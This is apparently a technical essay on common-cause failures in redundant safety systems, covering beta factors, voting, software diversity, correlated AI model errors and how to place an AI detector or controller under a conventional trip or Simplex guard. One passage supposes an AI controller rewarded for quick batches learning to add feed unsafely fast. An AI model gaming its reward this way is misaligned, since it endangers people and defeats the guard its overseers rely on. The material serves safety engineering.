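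Two-out-of-three voting is the usual compromise. The plant installs three channels and shuts down when any two agree, so one faulty channel can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. The response fails when any two channels are broken. Three channels make three possible pairs, so the independent term is three times as large as before:

two out of three = ((1 − β)λT)² + βλT/2.

The table gives the average probability of failure on demand for each arrangement.

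| Arrangement | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 8.8×10⁻³ | 8.8×10⁻³ | 8.8×10⁻³ |
| Two channels, either suffices | 1.0×10⁻⁴ | 9.6×10⁻⁴ | 1.4×10⁻³ |
| Three channels, any one suffices | 1.3×10⁻⁶ | 8.8×10⁻⁴ | 1.3×10⁻³ |
| Three channels, two must agree | 3.1×10⁻⁴ | 1.1×10⁻³ | 1.5×10⁻³ |

If there were no shared failures, a safety response that uses voting would be three times as likely to fail as one with two channels where either suffices. With β = 0.1, it is only about a sixth more likely to fail, because shared failures account for most of the failure probability in both designs.

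The reduction in false shutdowns is far bigger. If technicians repair a channel within a day of its first false signal, two unrelated false signals coincide about once in 6,000 years. Shared causes again account for nearly all the remaining false shutdowns. If one false signal in ten comes from a cause that affects every channel, the plant has a false shutdown about once a century.

Voting can reverse the managers' decision not to automate when each false shutdown costs 100 units. It cuts the yearly loss from 20 units to about 1, which is less than the gain of 9.9, so they should automate if the third channel is reasonably cheap. This holds only if the thermometers and controllers cause the false shutdowns, because a valve that closes by itself stops the feed regardless of the vote.

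There is some dispute about how to calculate the shared term. The standard beta model assumes that a shared cause always breaks every channel, but a cause might break only two channels out of three. That would defeat a two-out-of-three vote but do no harm where any one channel suffices. *Calculation of PFD using PDS method* (Lundteigen and Rausand) explains a method from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF that therefore multiplies the shared term by a factor that depends on the voting. *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (Groot, 2025) doubles the term for two-out-of-three voting, which would raise the reactor's figure from 1.1×10⁻³ to about 2×10⁻³. The managers would make the same decision with either figure, but a plant that had promised its regulator 10⁻³ would be at about twice that limit with the higher one.

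### The operator as a backup

When the automatic system fails, the operator may still notice the temperature and close a hand valve. An operator who fails one time in ten would reduce the combined failure probability from 9.6×10⁻⁴ to 9.6×10⁻⁵ (9.6×10⁻⁴ × 0.1), but only if the operator's failures are independent of the system's.

Swain and Guttmann's handbook, the source of the THERP diagnosis curve, also has formulas for dependent failures. The formulas use N, the chance that a person fails at a task when nothing has gone wrong beforehand, to calculate the chance that the person fails after an earlier failure, at five levels of dependence.

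| Dependence | Formula | Operator fails, N = 0.1 | System and operator both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.1 | 9.6×10⁻⁵ |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.145 | 1.4×10⁻⁴ |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.23 | 2.2×10⁻⁴ |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.55 | 5.3×10⁻⁴ |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 9.6×10⁻⁴ |

Swain and Guttmann devised these for one human action following another, so using them for a person who backs up a machine is an analogy. The analyst also picks the level by judgement, and that choice can change the answer tenfold.

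At high dependence, the operator's chance of failing cannot drop below one half. Training the operator until N fell from 0.1 to 0.01 would only improve the figure in the table from 0.55 to 0.505. Reducing the dependence would help far more, and in practice that mostly means giving the operator different information.

For example, a calibration error that keeps the automatic system from tripping also makes the operator's console show a falsely low temperature. Even an alert operator is not an independent check if they are reading the same faulty sensor.

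An analyst who knows the plant can get a better estimate than by picking a dependence level from a table. Suppose half of the shared failures are false readings that also fool the operator, and the other half are stuck valves that leave the readings correct. The operator catches none of the first half and misses one in ten of all other failures. The combined figure is then 4.9×10⁻⁴, close to the result for high dependence. Giving the operator a separate gauge on the reactor would recover most of the lost factor of ten.

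The same question comes up when an AI checks a person's work. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that researchers should judge AI safety tools by how well the person and the AI do together. In one example, a laboratory worker misses 20% of hazards and an AI assistant misses 30%, so together they miss 6%, which assumes zero dependence. At high dependence, the worker would miss 60% of the hazards that the AI missed, and the pair would miss 18%, only slightly better than the worker's 20% alone.

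Radpour describes uncritical deference to a wrong AI as the worst case, but expects the errors of an advisory AI to stay largely uncorrelated with human lapses. The paper's clinical evidence suggests a smaller benefit than its laboratory example does. In work it cites by Liu and colleagues, AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%, which leaves 55% of the original errors, compared with 30% in the example. This doesn't prove that the doctors' errors and the AI's were connected, since the AI may simply have been worse than the one in the example, but it is a reason to check whether they were before multiplying the two error rates.

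### Where beta values come from

Few plants see enough failures to measure β themselves, so most engineers use a checklist. The one in IEC 61508 has about 40 yes-or-no questions on topics like channel separation, the use of different technologies, and staff training. The total score gives a β between 0.5% and 5% for controllers, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves.

Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, find this checklist too coarse. A plant can move its channels further apart and still get the same β, because several answers usually have to improve before β drops to the next value. They also suspect that the 10% ceiling is too low for some equipment.

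Their suspicion comes from field data. The SINTEF team reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations and classified the failures with each plant's staff. They suggest a β of 12% for shutdown valves, 15% for gas detectors, fire detectors and process transmitters, and 20% for fire dampers. The handbook the Norwegian industry had been using gave values of 5% to 7% for the same equipment.

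With 15% for the whole channel, the reactor's pair fails on 1.4×10⁻³ of demands instead of 9.6×10⁻⁴. This lowers the pair by one safety integrity level, because the standard's third level requires a figure below 10⁻³.

The 15% is uncertain. In a group of 346 level transmitters, the team found 54 dangerous undetected failures, of which 13 belonged to three shared events. One event affected nine transmitters and the other two affected two each. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a β of 24%. A second method treats every shared event as a double failure and gives 13%. A third, which needs an assumption about how many transmitters each event could have reached, gives 18%. Without the nine-transmitter event, the first method would give only 9%.

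Some of the counting also raises β, because the team treated two valves that failed together as a shared failure even when no single safety response relied on both. Some types of equipment had no shared failures at some installations and a great many at others. For sensors and valves, I would still use these figures over the checklist's, since they at least come from equipment that broke.

The study has no data on controllers, because none of the installations labelled them in a way that let the team trace their failures, and there were few failures to trace. The checklist gives its lowest values of β to controllers, the part of the channel with the least field evidence.

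### Why software doesn't fit the formula

The beta model describes hardware that breaks at random at a steady rate. A software flaw, by contrast, is there from the first day and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. Engineers call such faults systematic.

Two controllers that run the same program on the same readings will make the same mistake, so β is close to 1 for software faults. The test interval also loses its meaning for these faults. In the formula, testing twice as often halves the shared term, but testing can't get a flawed program repaired the way it can a stuck valve.

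The calculation is clearer if λ excludes software and a separate term, q, gives the chance that the program mishandles an overheating. The probability that the reactor's two channels fail is then about 9.6×10⁻⁴ + q. If q is 10⁻³, the total roughly doubles. If q is 10⁻², the second channel is hardly worth adding. When a controller only compares one temperature with one limit, engineers can read the program and argue that q is tiny, but nobody can read a neural network that way.

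### What a plant can claim for an AI channel

Alternatively, testers can run the model on many demands and count its failures. If the model's true chance of failing is p, its chance of passing n independent demands in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers choose n to make that chance no more than 5%, which takes about 3/p demands. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 10⁻², they need 299 demands without a failure. For 10⁻³, they need 2,995. If the model fails once, they need about 4.7/p demands in total.

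At 95% confidence, a model that fails one time in a hundred still has a 5% chance of passing all 299 demands by luck. A developer who tests twenty such models should expect about one to pass.

Even twelve reactors would need about 250 years to produce 299 real demands, so the testers have to use a simulator. Their result then depends on several assumptions:

- The simulated overheatings occur in the same proportions as real ones.
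- Each demand is independent of the others, so 299 slight variations on one scenario don't count as 299.
- The testers recognise every failure.
- The model stays the same throughout, since a software update changes what the earlier tests were testing.

The first assumption is the hardest to defend. Suppose one in a hundred real overheatings involves a combination of faults that the simulator's designers never thought of, and the model always fails on it. The model could pass all 2,995 demands, and the testers would claim a failure probability of 10⁻³ when the true value was at least 10⁻². Running more simulations wouldn't reveal the error.

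Nuclear regulators in Canada, Britain and the United States take a stricter view. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) states that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". It adds that most AI systems are so complex that testing alone can't provide significant assurance of their safety. The regulators suggest getting that assurance from the design of the surrounding system, for example by using conventional equipment to limit what the AI can do.

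A run of 299 successes does put a limit on p for demands like those in the test, so the statement about quantification goes too far if taken literally. But engineers lack a way to show that the plant's real demands will be like the tested ones. With conventional software, they can partly make up for this by reasoning from tested inputs to untested ones. If a simple program trips at 201 degrees and they can see how it makes the comparison, they know that it will trip at 230. Adelard reports that AI models can have defects far from the boundaries where a tester would look, so a model that trips correctly at 201 and 240 degrees may still fail at 230.

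Adelard's study was published eighteen months after the regulators' statement, and its conclusions are no more optimistic. It concludes that an AI component can't currently achieve as low a probability of failure on demand as conventional software, and that the obstacles are effectively insurmountable for all but the simplest applications. Because nobody can list the inputs that cause an AI's failures, the study treats them as random as a practical approach, even though they are systematic in principle. The 3/p rule relies on the same assumption.

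Adelard objects that thousands of tests are impractical because a person usually has to judge whether each AI output is right. This objection has less force for the reactor, because a simulator can check automatically whether the temperature stayed below 200 degrees. A small model with a few numerical inputs and a clear measure of success is therefore a much better candidate for statistical testing than one that interprets video. Better methods may still take a while. The route map that accompanies the study in ONR's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* describes the technology as immature and depends heavily on research elsewhere in the nuclear and AI industries.

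The most cautious option is to claim no reliability gain from the AI. The trade magazine Operations Engineer reports advice that users should assume an AI component has failed if its failure would have significant consequences. In the reactor calculation, this means giving the AI channel a failure probability of 1. The plant may still benefit from the model, but it has to meet its safety target without it.

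Adding an AI channel could reduce failures substantially even if the reliability claimed for it is modest. Suppose the managers keep one conventional channel, which fails on 8.8×10⁻³ of demands, and add an AI channel for which they claim only that it works nine times in ten, a claim they can support with just 29 failure-free demands. If the two channels share nothing, they fail together on 8.8×10⁻⁴ of demands, which is slightly better than two good conventional channels with β = 0.1. But if a tenth of the conventional channel's failures also defeat the AI, perhaps because both read the same thermometer, the figure rises to 1.7×10⁻³, and testing the model by itself would not reveal the increase.

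## Finding what the redundant channels have in common

An engineer can find a shared thermometer, or any other link between channels, only by comparing the channels with each other.

### Tracing each channel from the reactor to the valve

The engineer traces one channel at a time, from the physical quantity, here the temperature of the liquid, to the point where the feed stops. At each step, the engineer records which item the channel uses and what that item needs to work. The list should give the temperature sensor's make and position, the circuit breaker that supplies it, and the reference instrument technicians use to calibrate it, because "temperature sensor" alone is too vague.

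The engineer then compares the lists. For each item that appears on more than one list, they ask what single event would defeat every channel that depends on that item, and what the staff would notice if the event happened. The table gives examples for the reactor.

| Shared item | An event that would defeat every channel | How it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor type and location | A hot spot forms at the far end of the vessel | Both readings look normal and agree |
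| Power supply | A circuit breaker opens | At once, if the feed valve closes on loss of power |
| Network | A failed switch stops new readings from arriving | The last temperature stays on the screen unless missing data raises an alarm |
| Clock | The time signal jumps ahead, and both controllers discard new readings as out of date | The temperature stops changing, which looks normal in a steady reactor |
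| Specification | It sets the trip at 220 degrees for a reactor that becomes dangerous at 200 | Both channels pass every test, because the testers use the same specification |
| Code | One bug, or one faulty update, reaches both controllers | Both give the same wrong output |
| Training data | It contains no overheating with a stopped stirrer | Both models report normal operation |
| Base model | Two models adapted from it inherit the same blind spot | Both models report normal operation |
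| Supplier | A bad batch of seals makes valves stick | Perhaps first at another plant |
| Maintenance crew | A technician uses a faulty reference on both sensors | When somebody calibrates with a different reference |
| Operator display | The transmitter that feeds the screen and both controllers sticks | The operator sees the same wrong number as the controllers |

A lost power supply is usually obvious. Staff are much less likely to notice when two channels agree on a plausible wrong value, because disagreement between channels is the usual sign of a bad sensor. The shared items that can cause this kind of false agreement are the ones to deal with first.

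Plant drawings show shared wires and pipes but not shared technicians, specifications or training data, so the engineer also needs purchasing records, maintenance schedules and the AI supplier's account of how it built the model. Components that appear different also need to be checked for shared parts or origins. Two brands of transmitter may contain the same chip, and two companies' models may both be adapted from the same freely available model.

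Once the engineer has found a shared item, the plant can replace it in one of the channels, add a way of detecting its failure, or accept it and allow for it in the beta factor.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) similarly checked seven techniques for keeping AI systems from causing harm against seven conditions that might defeat them. They tentatively concluded, from argument rather than experiment, that the techniques share many of these conditions. One condition is that the people in charge are unwilling or unable to pay for safety. This is easy to miss in a plant too, because a budget cut that postpones testing on every channel would not appear on any drawing.

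### Two frozen sensors over Spain

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 took off from Bilbao with 109 people on board. It had three angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that turn with the airflow, all with the same part number. An interim report by Germany's accident investigation bureau, BFU (2015), describes the incident that followed.

About eight minutes after take-off, at roughly 19,500 feet and −35°C, two of the sensors froze. The third kept working, but the angle the aircraft calculated from the frozen two stayed at about 4.5 degrees for the next hour and a half, which did no harm at first.

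The A321's stall protection lowers the nose when the angle of attack exceeds a limit, and that limit falls as the aircraft flies faster. By 8:03 the aircraft had accelerated enough to bring the limit down to 4.2 degrees, below the frozen reading. The co-pilot noticed something odd in the speed display and disconnected the autopilot. The protection activated at once and pushed the nose down.

The co-pilot pulled back on his sidestick, at times three-quarters of the way, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. After about 45 seconds the commander took over and pulled the stick all the way back. The aircraft levelled off at 27,000 feet, nearly 4,000 feet below where the descent began.

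The third sensor did not help because the flight computers used only the first two for control as long as both passed a consistency check. The check rejected any reading that was too far from the average of all three.

Suppose the two frozen sensors read 4.5 degrees and the working one reads 1.5. The average is 3.5, so the frozen sensors are one degree away from it and the working sensor is two degrees away. When two of three sensors are stuck at the same value, the working sensor is twice as far from the average as they are, whatever the true angle, so a check like this will always reject it first.

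This happened, but only about a minute after the nose went down. The rejection therefore didn't cause the dive, but it made the fault harder to find because the aircraft's fault message named the healthy sensor. Technicians on the ground suggested switching off that sensor's data unit if necessary. The crew tried this, but it had no effect.

The technicians then looked at the angle readings themselves and suspected that the other two sensors had frozen. At 8:59 the crew switched off the data unit for one of those two sensors, which disabled the stall protection. Until then, the pilots had been holding the stick back for nearly an hour to stay level.

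No AI was involved, but the same failure can happen with AI because two wrong channels outvote a correct one whatever the cause of their error. If a plant combines two models trained on the same data with one conventional sensor, the models can make the same error and outvote the sensor.

The kind of search described above would have found the shared part number and the shared exposure to cold, wet air, but it might not have revealed how the sensors became blocked. When the manufacturer examined all three sensors with the BFU present, nobody found any contamination, damage or defect that explained the blockage. An engineer should therefore keep a shared item on the list even when nobody can say exactly how it would fail.

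Maintenance can create the same condition. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, water entered two angle-of-attack sensors on an A320 when workers rinsed the aircraft in 2008. The water froze at altitude on a flight three days later. When the crew slowed down to check the stall protection, it did not engage, and the aircraft crashed near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. Over Spain, frozen sensors caused a spurious action instead, so the effect of this hidden fault depends on what the aircraft does next.

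After the A321 incident, Airbus and the European regulator quickly issued an emergency procedure for pilots. Under EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0135R3* (2018), airlines also had to replace the affected sensors in the captain's and first officer's positions with a Thales model that works better in bad conditions. One of the older models could stay in the standby position.

This leaves some aircraft with two sensors of one make and a third of another. The two Thales sensors are less likely to freeze, but if they froze at the same angle, a simple vote would again reject the third sensor. For diversity to help in a vote, no single cause should be able to make a majority of the channels fail.

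The software therefore had to improve as well. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2016) required flight computers that could better detect when several sensors were blocked at once. Aircraft with the older make of sensor in all three positions had to comply within five or ten months, and the rest had 25 months. The shorter deadlines probably reflect both the weakness of that make and its use in all three positions. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2019) then ordered a further upgrade, again because of blocked sensors.

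### Copies and rewrites of the same program

The first Ariane 5 rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which track a rocket's movement. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board (1996), they had identical hardware and software, and one was on standby. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, a rocket that gained horizontal speed much more slowly. On 4 June 1996, a number related to that speed grew too large for the format the program used, and both units shut down. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. The standby unit could have covered for a hardware fault, but the fault was in the software both units shared.

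An obvious remedy is to have different people write the second program. Engineers call this N-version programming, and its early supporters hoped that programs written separately would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small missile-defence program from one specification, and the researchers ran every version on a million test cases.

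Most of the programs were reliable. On average they failed about 7 cases in 10,000, and six of them never failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 130 of the million cases. They actually did so in 1,255, and in two of those cases eight programs failed.

The programmers had not copied each other, and they often made different mistakes. But some inputs, such as sets of points lying in a straight line, were harder than others, and different mistakes showed up on the same hard inputs.

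Supporters of N-version programming objected that the programmers were students, that the program was small, and that the experiment had not followed the method's rules for development and testing. Knight and Leveson replied that they had tested the assumption that versions fail independently and had never claimed that extra versions were useless. They had also limited their conclusion to the one problem they studied.

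In their data, a majority vote among three of the 27 programs would have failed about 19 times less often than a single program, averaged over every possible trio. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed more than 600 times less often. Professional programmers and better testing might have narrowed that gap, but a plant could not have known by how much before running its own experiment.

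Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, explain the gap with a simple model. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a particular input. It is high for hard inputs and low for easy ones. If two teams work separately, the chance that both versions fail on a random input is the average of θ², which is

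both fail = (average θ)² + variance of θ.

Programs written by separate teams would fail independently only if every input were equally hard. In practice, some inputs are harder than others, so the programs will fail together more often than independence predicts.

The variance term can be large. Suppose θ is 0.9 for the hardest 1% of overheatings and 0.001 for the rest. Each version then fails on about 1% of overheatings. If two versions failed independently, both would fail on 0.01% of overheatings, but in fact both fail on 0.81%. The second version catches fewer than one in five of the first one's failures.

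Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, so that different inputs are hard for each. Suppose one overheating in a hundred is still hard for the second version, but never one that is hard for the first. The two then fail together on only 0.002% of overheatings, one-fifth the rate expected if their failures were independent. Diversity can therefore help a great deal or hardly at all, depending on whether it changes which cases are hard.

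Cost used to limit N-version programming, since three programs cost about three times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made code so cheap that people are experimenting with many versions again. But if one language model writes all the versions, they share an author, unlike the student programs.

### Models that make the same mistakes

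In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used two public collections of multiple-choice results, one covering 71 models and the other 349. In the smaller collection, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the larger one, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

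Choosing models from different companies helped only a little. In the larger collection, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. Two models of average accuracy that shared neither still gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time. More accurate models agreed more, even after the researchers accounted for developer and architecture. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer had no publicly stated connection, yet they gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed.

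Some of this agreement is less worrying than it looks. One wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, so models would agree more often than if they chose wrong answers at random. A mistake in the answer key also causes every good model to be marked wrong for the same answer. Such mistakes could explain part of the link between agreement and accuracy, since the best models make few real errors.

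A shutdown decision also depends on how often two detectors miss the same overheating, which the 60% figure doesn't measure. A detector that reports only "overheating" or "normal" has just one way to miss an overheating, so two detectors that both miss it always give the same wrong answer.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) measured how often two image classifiers were both right or both wrong on the same image, and compared this with the rate their accuracy alone would predict. Convolutional networks, then the standard type of image model, were remarkably consistent with one another whatever their architecture, but their consistency with people was barely above chance.

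This gives some support to Radpour's expectation that an AI's errors will overlap little with a person's, but only in cases where people look at the scene themselves.

*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2022) compared image models that differed in settings, architecture, training method and dataset. It found that the more the training differed, the less the errors overlapped. Combining two differently trained models, each about 76.5% accurate, raised accuracy to 83.4%.

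All of these results come from quizzes and photographs, so their percentages don't apply to a reactor. The pattern is still useful because it fits Eckhardt and Lee's model. Training data largely determines which cases are hard. If the data contains no overheating with a stopped stirrer, every model trained on it has to extrapolate to that case, and models trained on the same examples tend to extrapolate alike. If somebody has labelled a dangerous condition as normal, every model trained on that data learns the same mistake.

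A shared base model has a similar effect. Developers often adapt a large pretrained model with a much smaller set of examples from the plant. If the base model represents two situations in nearly the same way, a few hundred examples may not be enough to separate them, and every model adapted from that base may confuse the two.

### Differences worth paying for

Retraining the same model from a different random starting point is the easiest way to add diversity, but usually the least effective. Training a different architecture on the same data is often not much better. Data from another source should help more, unless the second supplier bought it from the first or generated it with the same simulator.

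None of these changes helps if both models receive the same wrong reading. A second sensor in a different place protects against a local fault, and one that uses a different physical principle protects against more kinds of fault. For example, pressure rises with temperature in a closed reactor whose contents give off vapour, so a pressure gauge may still detect a temperature rise that a thermometer insulated by residue misses.

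A fixed rule that engineers write by hand shares no training data or base model with the AI. It can also be triggered by the cause of a problem. For example, a rule that closes the feed when cooling water has been low for thirty seconds may act before the temperature rises. However, the same people may have written the rule and designed the simulator that produced the AI's training data. If they assumed that the stirrer always keeps the liquid at an even temperature, both channels depend on that assumption.

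Diversity makes maintenance harder, because technicians have to learn two kinds of equipment, stock spares for both, and may confuse the procedures. Diversity is worth adding where the search has found a specific event that would defeat both channels, but it is harder to justify as a general precaution.

The plant can measure how much the second channel helps by running both channels on the same simulated overheatings and counting the ones that both miss. Suppose each misses 10 in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both would miss the same overheating about once in 10,000, so even one joint miss in a test of 1,000 would be a warning. If they share seven misses, the second channel catches only three of the ten that the first one misses. The simulations have to include faulty sensors as well as faulty reactors, or they will leave out many of the events in the table.

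### One thermocouple for two detectors

Now suppose the managers pair a conventional trip with an AI detector, and both read the same thermocouple, a junction of two metals whose voltage depends on temperature. The thermocouple sits in a metal pocket in the vessel and connects to a transmitter, where the signal splits. One branch goes to the conventional controller, which closes one feed valve, and the other goes to the AI, which closes a second valve.

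Both channels share everything before the split. If the thermocouple breaks, a good transmitter detects the open circuit and reports a fault. But if its two wires touch just outside the vessel, they form a new junction there, and the transmitter reports the lower temperature at that point. If residue builds up around the pocket, the reading lags behind a fast rise. The last two faults, like a bad calibration, give both channels a believable number that is too low.

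The AI also receives pressure and cooling-water flow readings, but it may not use them. If the temperature rose in every overheating in the training data, the model may have learned to rely on temperature alone. Testers can check this by simulating overheatings in which the thermocouple reading stays at 150 degrees. A model that uses the other signals will still detect most of the simulated overheatings.

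The effect on reliability is easy to estimate. Take the earlier failure figures, 8.8×10⁻³ for the conventional channel and 0.1 for the AI, and let s be the fraction of the conventional channel's failures that also defeat the AI. Then

both fail = 8.8×10⁻³ × (s + 0.1(1 − s)).

Suppose 30% of the conventional channel's failures come from the thermocouple and transmitter, 10% from the controller and 60% from the valve, and that the AI relies on temperature alone. The table also includes a version of the plan in which both channels close the same valve.

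| What the AI shares with the conventional trip | s | Both fail | Improvement over the trip alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 8.8×10⁻⁴ | 10 times |
| Only the calibration, behind a tenth of sensor failures | 0.03 | 1.1×10⁻³ | 8 times |
| The thermocouple and transmitter | 0.3 | 3.3×10⁻³ | 2.7 times |
| The thermocouple, transmitter and valve | 0.9 | 8.0×10⁻³ | 1.1 times |

A better model would hardly help if the AI shared the thermocouple and transmitter. Even if it missed just one overheating in a hundred, the combined figure would fall only from 3.3×10⁻³ to 2.7×10⁻³, because the AI can't correct a reading it has no other way to check.

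The managers would do better to remove temperature from the AI's inputs and train it on pressure and cooling-water flow alone. The AI would probably become less accurate, but even if it missed two overheatings in ten, the two channels would fail together on 1.8×10⁻³ of demands, provided they shared nothing else. The engineer would have to repeat the search to check that condition, since the pressure gauge may be on the same circuit breaker as the thermocouple.

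## Deciding where the AI sits in the protection

An AI detector that shares nothing with the conventional trip can still leave the reactor worse protected, depending on how engineers connect the two. Suppose the conventional trip fails on one overheating in 1,000, the AI fails on one in ten, and their failures are independent. If either can close the feed, the protection fails only when both do, on one overheating in 10,000. If the AI can cancel the conventional trip, the protection fails when either does, on about one overheating in ten.

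The AI could also run the reactor while the conventional trip protects it, or it could be the only detector if no simple sensor can recognise the hazard. The table shows what happens in each arrangement when the AI's output is missing, wrong or late.

| Arrangement | AI silent | AI wrong | AI late |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI runs the process and a conventional trip guards it | Valves stay put until a backup controller takes over or the trip acts | The trip shuts the reactor down | Control becomes unsteady, but the trip doesn't wait for the AI |
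| Either the AI or the conventional trip can shut down | The conventional trip works alone | After a miss, the trip still acts. A false alarm stops production | The trip has probably acted already |
| The AI can veto the conventional trip | The shutdown goes ahead only if silence counts as consent | A real shutdown doesn't happen | The shutdown goes ahead, or waits for an answer |
| The AI is the only detector | There is no protection | A miss becomes an accident unless a person steps in | The response may come too late |

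### A conventional guard around an AI controller

ENEOS Materials uses this arrangement on its purification tower. The AI's errors change how often the plant relies on the trip, but not the trip's chance of failing. With one overheating every ten years, a trip that fails one time in 1,000 allows an accident about once in 10,000 years. If the AI's mistakes raise the rate to one overheating a year, the same trip allows an accident about once in 1,000 years. The managers should therefore count every trip the AI causes, including the harmless ones.

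The trip also covers only the hazards its designers listed, and the designers had human operators in mind. An AI rewarded for finishing batches quickly might learn to add feed fast while the reactor is cool, which no operator ever did. The temperature would look normal while unreacted feed built up in the vessel.

If the AI stops responding, something else has to take over. CISA and its partner agencies advise industrial sites to have a failsafe that returns an AI-run process to conventional automation or manual control, and to set performance thresholds that trigger the switch. A simple timer can detect an unresponsive AI by raising a fault whenever the AI misses a deadline, but it can't detect an AI that sends wrong commands on time.

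The guard also has to stay switched on. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber had disabled whenever its experimental driving system was in control. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, and the factory system avoided the collision in 17. Volvo had an interest in that result, but even a much less effective system would have been better than none.

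### Either one can shut the reactor down

When the AI is an extra trigger, the chance that both miss an overheating is

0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001.

Under the earlier decision rule, this tenfold improvement has only a small benefit, and the AI's false shutdowns add to the trip's own. With one overheating every ten years and an accident costing 1,000 units, the extra trigger saves 0.1 × 0.0009 × 1,000 = 0.09 units a year, or $900. If a false shutdown costs 10 units, the AI pays for itself only if it causes less than one every 111 years. Few trained models are likely to do that well, and no plant could confirm that a particular model did.

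An extra trigger is worth more where the conventional protection is weak. The same AI saves about 0.8 units a year when added to a single conventional channel, which fails on 8.8×10⁻³ of overheatings, and it breaks even there at one false shutdown every 13 years. The managers could also have the AI take a gentler action. If it only throttles the feed, and a false alarm costs 0.1 units in slower production, it breaks even at nearly one false alarm a year, even when added to the better trip.

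### The AI can cancel a shutdown

A veto is tempting because it attacks false shutdowns directly. A model that reads pressure, flow and temperature together might recognise that a sudden jump in one thermometer is a loose wire. But a real shutdown now happens only if the trip works and the AI lets it through, so the chance of failure is

1 − (0.999 × 0.9) = 0.1009,

or about 0.101. The 0.1 here is the chance that the AI mistakes a real overheating for a false alarm.

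That is about a hundred times worse than the trip alone, and no better than the operator the managers wanted to replace. The decision rule can still favor the veto. Suppose each false shutdown causes a loss of 100 units, the trip causes one every five years, and the AI correctly cancels nine in ten of them. Compared with the trip alone, the veto reduces losses from false shutdowns by 18 units a year and increases losses from accidents by about 10, so it appears worthwhile.

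But the trip alone was already not worthwhile at that cost. The plant loses about 12 units a year in total with the veto, 10 with only the operator, and about 1.1 with two-out-of-three voting among conventional channels.

The managers may still want the AI to be able to veto a trip. If the trip waits for the AI's permission, it will never act while the AI's computer is down. If it instead goes ahead unless the AI objects within two seconds, a failed or slow AI can't block it, but a mistaken objection still can. Engineers can limit the harm from a wrong veto by adding a higher temperature at which the reactor shuts down regardless of the AI's output. This works if the reactor can still shut down safely from that higher temperature.

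An AI can have a veto over the conventional trip without it being labelled as one. An AI that filters noise out of a temperature signal before the signal reaches the trip can filter out a real overheating. An AI that can adjust the trip's set point or put the trip into maintenance bypass can also keep it from responding. An engineer looking for vetoes should ask whether any output of the AI, however odd, could prevent the trip from acting.

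Even a plain timer can have the same effect. Uber's driving system detected an imminent collision about 1.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian in Tempe, but then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because of false alarms.

### The AI is the only detector

Simple sensors like thermometers and pressure switches can't recognise a child about to run into the road. If a camera and a trained model are the only way to detect a hazard, the AI's failure probability of 0.1 is the failure probability of the whole automatic response. This may still be much better than having no detector, but the owner can't justify claiming a lower failure probability.

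The easiest failure to handle is the AI going silent. The reactor can close its feed when the AI stops sending a regular signal, but a car needs a gentler fallback than stopping abruptly in its lane. For wrong or late outputs, the remaining option is to limit the harm the AI's mistakes can cause. A slower vehicle needs less warning, and Adelard gives the example of a robot confined to an area where it cannot cause a hazard.

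A simple sensor may also be able to cover part of the job. A lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can't tell a child from a bollard, but it can detect that something solid is ahead, which is often enough for emergency braking.

### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the best-known way to combine the two kinds of controller in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). His Simplex architecture has a complex controller that performs well but nobody can verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between them.

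At each step, the complex controller proposes an action, and the switch checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe after that action. If it could, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over. This check is much easier to compute than whether the proposed action is the best one, which the switch never has to determine.

The switching point comes from working backwards from the danger. Suppose the reactor's simple controller does nothing but close the feed and cool at full power, and that the reactor becomes dangerous at 200 degrees. After the feed closes, the unreacted feed already in the vessel goes on producing heat. With invented numbers, each kilogram of it adds 0.1 degrees despite the cooling. The engineer allows 3 degrees for sensor error, and 10 for the worst the AI could do between one check and the moment the valve is fully closed.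 The simple controller has to take over before the sum of these reaches the limit:

T + 0.1m + 13 = 200,

where T is the temperature and m is the unreacted feed in kilograms.

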